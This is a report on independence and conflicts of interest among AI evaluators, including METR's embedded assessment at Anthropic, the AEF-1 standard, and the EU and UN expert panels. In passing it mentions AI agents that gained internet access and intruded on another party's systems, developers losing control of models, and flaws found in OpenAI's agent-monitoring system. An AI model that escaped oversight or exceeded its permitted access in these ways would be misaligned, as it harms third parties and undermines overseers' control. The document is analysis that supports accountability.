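First Proof, an AI test launched in 2026, also takes its questions from research mathematicians. It asks for full proofs, whereas FrontierMath's original problems have answers that a computer can check. A model can sometimes reach such an answer by a numerical shortcut without being able to justify it. First Proof's problems are unpublished, nobody may help the model while it works, and referees review the proofs anonymously, according to the newsletter article *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*. Entrants to the public track must submit a full transcript and a record of the attempt's cost.

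*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Companies can't practise on the test because its problems are new, but ten problems give only a rough measurement. A score of 6 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

Using referees also makes First Proof depend more on human judgment than FrontierMath does. A referee who consults for an AI company might judge that company's proof more generously if its style revealed which model wrote it. Anonymous review reduces this risk, but to judge how much remains, readers would need to know who funds the test and what interests its organisers and referees have.

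### Firms that sell both training data and evaluations

Some companies hire experts to write training material for AI developers and also publish rankings of the developers' models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its own leaderboard. Such a company has a reason to choose questions that its customers' models answer well. It may also pay the same experts to write a customer's training answers and later grade the customer's model. OpenAI's physicians have a similar double role, although they work for the developer itself.

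Bansal and Maini argue that this can bias a ranking even if everyone acts in good faith, because experts may prefer answers that resemble their own. They tested the idea with AI models in place of human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost equal rankings at the time, each answered 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to each one.

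GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39% of the time, a difference of about 12 percentage points. In a simulated ranking that used the same rating system as a popular leaderboard, changing the judge moved each copy's rating by 44 points. Developers have publicly boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points.

Human experts may show a weaker effect than a single AI model, which has a consistent style. A hundred physicians or mathematicians write in many different ways, so their preferences may partly cancel out. But a company can give its experts a common style guide, which would make them more alike. Bansal and Maini did not find the bias in Scale AI's actual rankings. Maini works for DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, and may therefore have a commercial interest in the subject.

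They propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their ties to developers, and that different organisations handle training and evaluation. But a mathematician could still write training problems for one firm and grade answers for another. People who design benchmarks can also move into the training business, as Besiroglu and three other Epoch employees did when they left to found Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work. An evaluation firm could measure the bias directly by asking experts who had never worked on a customer's training data to regrade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

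## METR and the AEF-1 standard: evaluators working inside AI companies

Epoch AI could test o3 once OpenAI had released it. But outsiders cannot see how a company trains its models, or what its unreleased models can do, unless the company gives them access. In autumn 2026 several AI companies offered to host embedded evaluators, meaning third-party evaluators who work inside the company with access close to that of its staff. Embedded evaluators see far more than outside testers do, but they work alongside the people they judge, and the company may limit what they publish.

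### Proposals and first placements

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what other companies did. By 18 September Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had called for similar arrangements.

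Amodei compared the role to that of the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees, and whom the bank cannot send away. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

METR's team had started at Anthropic on 12 August, before the proposal. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give the team employee-like access. Anthropic provided workspace and equipment for six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI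 announced its own embedded assessors in November.

Anthropic says that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria do not rule out other relationships. For example, SecureBio had helped develop virology tasks for Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, and a consulting firm such as Accenture may do other business with a company it evaluates.

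### The evaluators' letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, set out what evaluators wanted from the companies. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan.

The signatories want evaluation organisations that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with these companies, and that accept no reward that depends on their findings. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate their conflicts of interest. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors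 and be able to speak directly to its board.

Under these conditions, a company could redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety. It could not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The letter also calls for funding that would continue after a harsh report.

Some of the signatories lead or work for organisations that could do these evaluations, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They signed in a personal capacity, but their employers would gain work if companies adopted the plan. Most of the conditions also restrict the companies more than the evaluators, who give up little by asking for more access and editorial control.

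### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

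The team worked at Anthropic until 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its work was equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs, or about 28 person-weeks in total. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

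METR had seen much less when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR (2026) says it relied mainly on earlier background research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

Anthropic did not pay METR for the work inside the company, but it gave the team free use of its models in the form of tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data. METR also uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies for its general research and engineering. Free use of a model is hard to object to when METR is testing that model, but free tokens for other projects save METR money. The review of colonoscopy software counted the free loan of equipment as a tie, and by that standard METR has ties to several companies it evaluates. METR's account of its funding does not state the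 value of the tokens, so outsiders cannot tell how much losing them would affect METR.

Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but it had its own figures and could have guessed what METR would report. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the split.

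### What Anthropic could remove

Anthropic's rights over METR's text differed between publications. It could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, which appeared in Anthropic's own system card. It could veto the whole of a later review of its August risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

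| METR's publication (2026) | Anthropic's rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment review, October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes that left the conclusions intact |
| Research acceleration, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

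The broadest redaction rights did not lead to the heaviest redactions, because evaluators who see more confidential material also have more to leave out. The October reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had spent weeks with confidential data.

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, so Anthropic could not suppress the study. This matters because unpublished trials seem to account for much of the bias in company-funded drug research. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. The omissions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without them, readers cannot check the central estimate, and METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

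Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who worries about a race to build powerful AI might welcome such redactions, but so would a company protecting its lead. The open letter would probably allow many of them as intellectual property, though only for a limited time.

Even with redactions, METR's access revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Anthropic's public wording is consistent with that number, but "roughly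 two" would have been more informative.

METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Many people have relied on METR's judgment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the main finding to "an independent monitoring group". Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment had led many people to expect faster progress. The evaluators' ties matter more when readers cannot see the evidence.

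### An evaluator with a job offer

One member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed that this person received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

The review was a real safeguard because the estimate depended on technical choices that a colleague could check. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. But a reviewer is less likely to notice a question nobody asked in an interview, or an objection nobody raised when Anthropic dropped the compute check. Recusal would have dealt with those risks, but a small team would have lost one of its members.

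Rapid progress could please Anthropic's investors but alarm regulators, so the temptation may have been to avoid friction with future colleagues rather than to push the estimate up or down.

After declining the offer, the person no longer stood to get that job, but they may have hoped for it during part of the work. It was therefore useful that METR included the disclosure with its assessment.

### METR's policy and its money

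METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports. Under its guidance, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and what the person involved contributed, then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR who read those details would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

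The FDA uses a similar test for ties that fall short of a legal conflict. Both tests require insiders to guess what an outsider would think, which is difficult when they know and trust the colleague concerned. METR's practice is better in one respect, because it commits to disclosing unresolved conflicts, while the FDA does not publish its authorisations.

Some ties affect the whole organisation. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated people they were auditing would count as conflicted, and that METR might have to recuse itself by that standard. If most of its staff share these ties, METR cannot resolve the conflict by giving the evaluation to an unconflicted colleague.

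Donations fund most of METR's work. Its donors include the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has accepted no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The policy on its website does not mention former employees or investors, who may also own shares.

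Other evaluators have different rules on payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks clients for the market rate. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits payment and donations if they are disclosed.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
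| Payment from AI companies | Has accepted none | Permitted, but no paid evaluations so far | Generally asks for fair market value |
| Other money | Refuses donations from frontier company employees | 38% of 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI | Refuses separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates |
| Staff with conflicts | Mitigates where possible and discloses the rest | Recuses anyone with a significant financial interest | Recuses anyone with a financial interest |

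Apollo's approach is easy to understand. An AI company pays for a piece of work, the fee does not depend on the result, and Apollo takes no other grants or investments from that company. But the company can still decide not to hire Apollo again. METR depends on donors instead of fees.

Transluce has the largest visible tie of the three. Anthropic employees gave 32% of its 2025 revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees gave 6%. Transluce publishes these percentages, so readers can judge the tie for themselves. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce accepts no funding that gives a donor editorial control. But a report that angered Anthropic's staff could put almost a third of Transluce's income at risk, and a report that damaged a competitor might please them.

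### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent third-party evaluations. It is about 19 pages long, including a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt it.

Four of AEF-1's provisions concern independence. The company whose system is being evaluated must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. This disclosure must include certain equity stakes, including any that a competitor holds in the evaluator. The evaluator must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or its direct competitors.

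The ban on control is a structural safeguard, whereas the provisions on equity and employment require only disclosure.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

On 28 November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published a post questioning how independent the forum's members are. Some people involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. On 3 December he criticised the standard in a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, saying it was full of loopholes that other fields had already closed. He observed that nearly all of the standard's 39 references are about AI and that it cites little of the large literature on conflicts of interest.

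Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is that someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no to the question about simultaneous work. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He gives three examples. METR answered no for the assessment that involved job talks with Anthropic. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and then contributed to its May 2026 report on several companies, including OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his previous job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, contributed to the GPT-4o system card and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

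The wording of the question supports this criticism. The best defence is that evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts in general, which could cover recent jobs and pending offers. METR did disclose the job talks, so that example shows only that the checklist is weak. Cunningham's case is more troubling for the standard, because under a general duty each evaluator decides whether an old job is relevant. A look-back period that only required disclosure would exclude nobody, so the shortage of experts is a poor argument against adding one.

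Bak-Coleman also points out that the rule on control covers only the company under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic without breaking the rule. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

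He is right about the text here too. The omission is odd, because the question about staff does cover direct competitors. The forum's open letter is stricter. It would rule out an organisation that any frontier AI company owned or governed, though it might still allow a minority investment. There is evidence of this danger in medicine, where psychiatric drugs did worst in studies funded by a competitor.

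Bak-Coleman's complaint about family ties is harder to settle. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company under test and whose father invested in it and funds the evaluation, and writes that none of the checklist's specific questions would catch these ties. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts plainly should catch them, but an evaluator might not think to mention a father's investments. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, and its minimum rule on recusal covers interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant, but would not automatically exclude someone whose sister owned shares. The federal law on FDA advisers' finances also concentrates on spouses and children, so AI evaluators are not unusually lax.

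According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 cannot solve the problem of future access. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosing this is honest, but METR still has an incentive to be gentle. A standard for evaluators can't oblige a company to invite them back, which is why the open letter asks companies for protection against retaliation. Until companies provide it, METR's willingness to publish criticism is the main evidence that the incentive has not stopped it from speaking out.

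Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor's stake could count as a potential conflict "relevant to the evaluation", but many evaluators would not know what their donors own. They could ask their largest donors and publish the answers. Transluce already reports whether it has received money from the developer it is evaluating, that developer's immediate competitors, or their employees, but this does not show what shares its other donors hold.

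AEF-1's defenders could reply that it was meant only to set minimum conditions, and the forum concedes in its letter that far more work is necessary. That is fair for a new standard, but an evaluator that meets the minimum can still present its work as independent, and few readers will look up what the minimum leaves out.

### From investors to charities to evaluators

Bak-Coleman's first post describes indirect ties between AI companies and evaluators. Wealthy people who invest in AI companies also give to charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who leads the forum member Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust evaluators of oil companies if money reached them in the same way.

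An investor could influence an evaluator through this chain in two ways. A bad report might lower the value of shares that a charity relies on, leaving it less to give away, or the donor might dislike the report and stop giving. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, with a fifth of it in one AI company, and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. A report that cut the share price by 10% would cost the foundation $20 million, or 2% of its assets. The evaluator would lose $100,000 if the foundation reduced all its grants by 2%, but the full $5 million if the donor cancelled the grant over the report.

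The donor's discretion is therefore the more serious concern, and transferring shares to a charity does not remove it. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have made such transfers. Such a donor can no longer profit personally from a favourable report, but may still decide which evaluators stay funded. Having many donors with different interests weakens that power. METR's donor list is fairly varied, though it does not show how much each one gives.

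Medicine has some similar arrangements, but no good measurement of how much influence remains when an investor pays a charity and the charity pays an evaluator. Bak-Coleman's drug and tobacco comparisons don't provide one, because in both cases the company paid directly. For the drug industry, he links to the Cochrane review, which measured sponsorship by a product's maker. His tobacco example is a foundation that Philip Morris itself funded. FDA committee members who belong to advocacy groups with drug company money are a closer match. Kanter and Mankowitz counted how often such members attended, but that count does not show whether the money changed their votes.

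METR's record gives little support to the idea that its funding makes it lenient with AI companies. In May 2026, it criticised the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). It objected to the sample size and wording of a staff survey, among other things. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

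These findings do less to address the opposite suspicion, that some donors want to hear that AI is dangerous. METR's stated mission includes warning the world before humanity loses control of AI, and donors who share that fear may be especially willing to support it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that directs large sums to preventing catastrophes, including from AI. An NPR report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), found many open questions about the field's independence and its science.

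METR's finding that progress at Anthropic accelerated is awkward because investors might welcome it, and so might donors who worry about AI. Faster progress could raise the company's value and strengthen the case that AI is becoming dangerous. A donor who owns shares in the company and fears a catastrophe could have both interests. METR did publish reasons why the true acceleration might be lower, including that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

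A second evaluator with different funders could check METR's estimate if it received the unredacted evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Her employer may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but her point is still sound, because outsiders cannot repeat an analysis when most of its best evidence is confidential.

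## Public rules on expert independence: the EU, the UN and US proposals

AEF-1 applies only to evaluators who choose to adopt it. The European Union has put rules on expert independence into law, the United Nations requires the members of its AI panel to disclose their interests, and some US states have begun to regulate AI auditors. The EU experts covered by these rules can prompt a regulator to investigate a model, while the UN panel summarises research.

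### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. A panel of up to 60 outside experts advises it. The panel helps develop tests and advises on which models pose systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). It can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model it considers dangerous. The Commission may then demand documents from the model's maker or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation.

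An alert needs the votes of a majority of members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled, so one expert with a conflict of interest would rarely decide the outcome. One expert would have more influence over a task given to a small team. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission may give a task to a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, so a single conflicted expert would make up a third of the team.

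The regulation requires experts to be independent of every AI provider, not just the one under discussion. During their two-year term, they may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule needs some limit like this because even a chatbot subscription is a contract, but the wording leaves the AI Office to decide which contracts matter.

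The ban does not mention past jobs or shares, but experts must declare any that could compromise their independence or could reasonably be seen to do so. The same applies to the circumstances of close family members. Experts must update their declarations when anything changes, and the panel's secretariat must publish them. The Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, and the AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules.

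The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office requests. Members who draft an alert on their own initiative earn nothing for it, so they have no direct financial reason to raise a false alarm. But most of their income must come from other employers and funders, so those sources matter when assessing conflicts of interest.

The European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. It said most work at universities and the others in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

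The members include Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. The ban does not cover Brundage's former job. Hobbhahn's case is less clear because Apollo generally charges AI companies for its evaluations. The regulation bars contracts between a provider and an expert, but does not mention contracts between a provider and the expert's employer. The declarations are public, so outsiders can at least check which ties the Commission has accepted.

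The AI Act requires the AI Office to actively manage potential conflicts of interest. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) considers such management impossible. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It also warns that providers could successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial, as happened in a case about pharmaceuticals. A company could then escape an unwelcome decision by citing an expert's ties, perhaps even ties to the company itself. This gives the Commission a practical reason to be strict, though excluding everyone whose university has taken money from an AI company might leave too few experts.

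### External evaluators under the EU's code

The EU also expects AI companies to bring in outside evaluators. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to *AI Audits*, a memo that compares European and American rules, a company following the code sends the AI Office a report on its model that covers independent external evaluations and security reviews.

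In July 2026 the AI Office proposed a system for scoring these evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the online workshop where the office presented the idea to experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should know the relevant field, have the skills to assess systemic risks, and be free from the company's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The participants suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office had chosen them partly for their experience of evaluating models, so some may later receive scores under a system they helped to shape.

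A score can distinguish an evaluator with one small contract from one that gets half its income from the company. A yes-or-no rule would have to treat them alike or set an arbitrary limit. But scoring could let expertise make up for a lack of independence. If the Office averaged the two scores, an evaluator with 10 out of 10 for qualifications and 2 for independence would do as well as one with 6 for each. Setting a minimum score for independence would prevent this. In its report on the workshop, published in October, the Office describes its views as subject to change.

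### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises existing research for governments, and does not test products or regulate companies. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. A member with a conflict of interest could influence which risks the panel emphasises and which studies it relies on.

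On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents gained access to the internet and intruded on another party's systems. Four days later the British news outlet Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, identified the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

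That acknowledgement is not an admission of bias, and the alleged ties between the companies and the members are indirect, running through donors. As with METR's donors, such ties could encourage members to play down the incident or to emphasize it.

The brief is some evidence against a charge that the members were lenient. It attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and discusses civil liability as a way to make companies pay for harm. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that it still treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. This technical emphasis could also reflect what the members study, so it is weak evidence that donors influenced them.

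The panel's rules rely heavily on disclosure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if appointed. The United Nations' *FAQ* presents this duty and the members' service in a personal capacity as the safeguards of their independence. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures and has no rule on when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

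Governments left these gaps because they could not agree on detailed principles, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. By contrast, member states of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) decide its policy on conflicts of interest. The UN may have gone further than the resolution requires. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the UN assessed declarations before nominating members and agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal. But the declarations are not published, so the public cannot judge whether those remedies were adequate.

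Critics had raised this problem before the Byline Times story. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts and no declarations by individual members. They did not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members and wrote that the omissions were not evidence of capture. They wanted the UN to publish everyone's declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its experts' declarations confidential but has a committee review them. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

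Tucker and colleagues also found that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers or groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do, although its report warned about developers assessing their own systems. Members' declarations of interest would not reveal this source of bias. The panel would have to report who funded each important study and explain how it allowed for the funders' interests.

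Some concerns about the panel involve governments and public roles rather than companies. When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Kahl focuses more on experts who hold several public roles. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on both the EU's panel and the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research fund. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded.

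The British government said the board has no role in choosing which projects receive grants, but did not answer a question in Parliament about what the board's members had declared. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but argues that each institution should consider an expert's other roles where they affect its own work. Publishing declarations would make this easier. Bengio also belongs to the EU panel, so anyone can read the declaration he made there, but UN members without a similar second role may have no public declaration.

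### US laws and bills

US proposals mostly concern organisations that would check AI systems, rather than panels that advise officials. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, surveyed these proposals in September 2026 in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, which covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. Some proposals would require audits of particular uses of AI, and others would have a government body approve systems before release. A third group would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify models against set requirements.

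The main federal proposal for such bodies is the Great American AI Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Verifiers would have to examine the models with their own tools, and attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom developed the idea of verification organisations and campaigns for it. Virginia has ordered a study of whether the state could license such organisations.

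In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside evaluation, SB 813 and AB 1405. An analysis by the California Assembly, written before SB 813 passed, describes a new state commission that would set standards for AI auditors' assessments, decide which auditors qualify as verification organisations, and create procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's registration. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 sets up the register of auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registered auditor in California could lose its registration, whereas an auditor that breached a voluntary standard such as AEF-1 would mainly risk its reputation.

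A New York bill uses a narrow definition of independence. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a third-party verifier as a person other than an affiliate of a large frontier developer. Lawyers normally use "affiliate" for a company under the same ownership or control, so on its own the definition would exclude a developer's subsidiary but not a firm that earned most of its income from the developer or employed the developer's former staff. The Assembly referred the bill to its science and technology committee on 29 July 2026.

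Even a strict definition of independence would not guarantee useful assessments. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor with no ties could have checked everything the law required and still missed the most important harms.

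### How the rules compare

The EU and UN rules differ most in what the public can see and in what happens to an expert with a conflict.

| | EU scientific panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Which ties count | Bans jobs and relevant contracts with AI providers; requires disclosure of other interests, including those of close family | Requires disclosure of financial, professional and personal interests |
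| How far back the rules look | The ban covers only the current term; the regulation sets no period for other interests | No set period |
| Public declarations | Yes | Not required |
| Action on a conflict | The Commission can assign the task to someone else; the AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules | No rule in the resolution, though the UN has reportedly agreed on recusal where necessary |

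Suppose a virologist left an AI company last month, still owns shares in it and is married to one of its managers. She could join the EU panel because her job has ended. She would have to declare the shares and the marriage, the public could read her declaration, and the Commission could exclude her from work on that company. On the UN panel, she would have to disclose much the same facts, but the public might never learn of them. Under the definition in the New York bill, she could verify the company's compliance unless another rule prevented it.

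Neither the EU regulation nor the UN resolution has a cooling-off period, so an expert could take a job with an AI company the day after leaving either panel. They also don't require officials to explain why they let an expert with a conflict of interest take part, whereas the FDA must give its reasons when it grants a waiver. The EU publishes experts' declarations, which show the tie but not why the Commission considered it acceptable.

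## Which safeguards carry over from medicine to AI evaluation

Medicine has tried many more safeguards than the EU and the UN apply to their AI experts, and researchers have measured the effects of a few. Most of the safeguards protect at least one of the five points where a tie can influence an evaluation: the choice of question, the design of the test, the grading, the interpretation and the decision to publish. But several depend on conditions that AI evaluation lacks.

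### How AI evaluation differs from a drug trial

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator can hardly afford to lose one as a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that in other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator that worked only for frontier AI companies would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit.

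These companies also decide who may test their unreleased models. A drug company controls its product before approval too, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the trial results. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit, and the audits do not begin until 2028.

A drug stays the same molecule for decades, but an AI company may change a model several times a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

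The findings may also stay secret. Illinois will let developers redact the published audit reports if they describe and justify the redactions. Developers must keep the unredacted reports until five years after they stop deploying the model, but the law gives no state body an explicit right to see them.

### A public payments register

AI companies do not have to report what they pay a virologist to test a chatbot, and no database like Open Payments records it. A register of these payments would not directly protect any of the five points, because it leaves the tie in place, and the disclosure experiments suggest that declaring a tie can make advice worse. It would mainly let other people find ties that experts have not declared. Without a register, a ban on shares or recent consulting depends on the expert's honesty.

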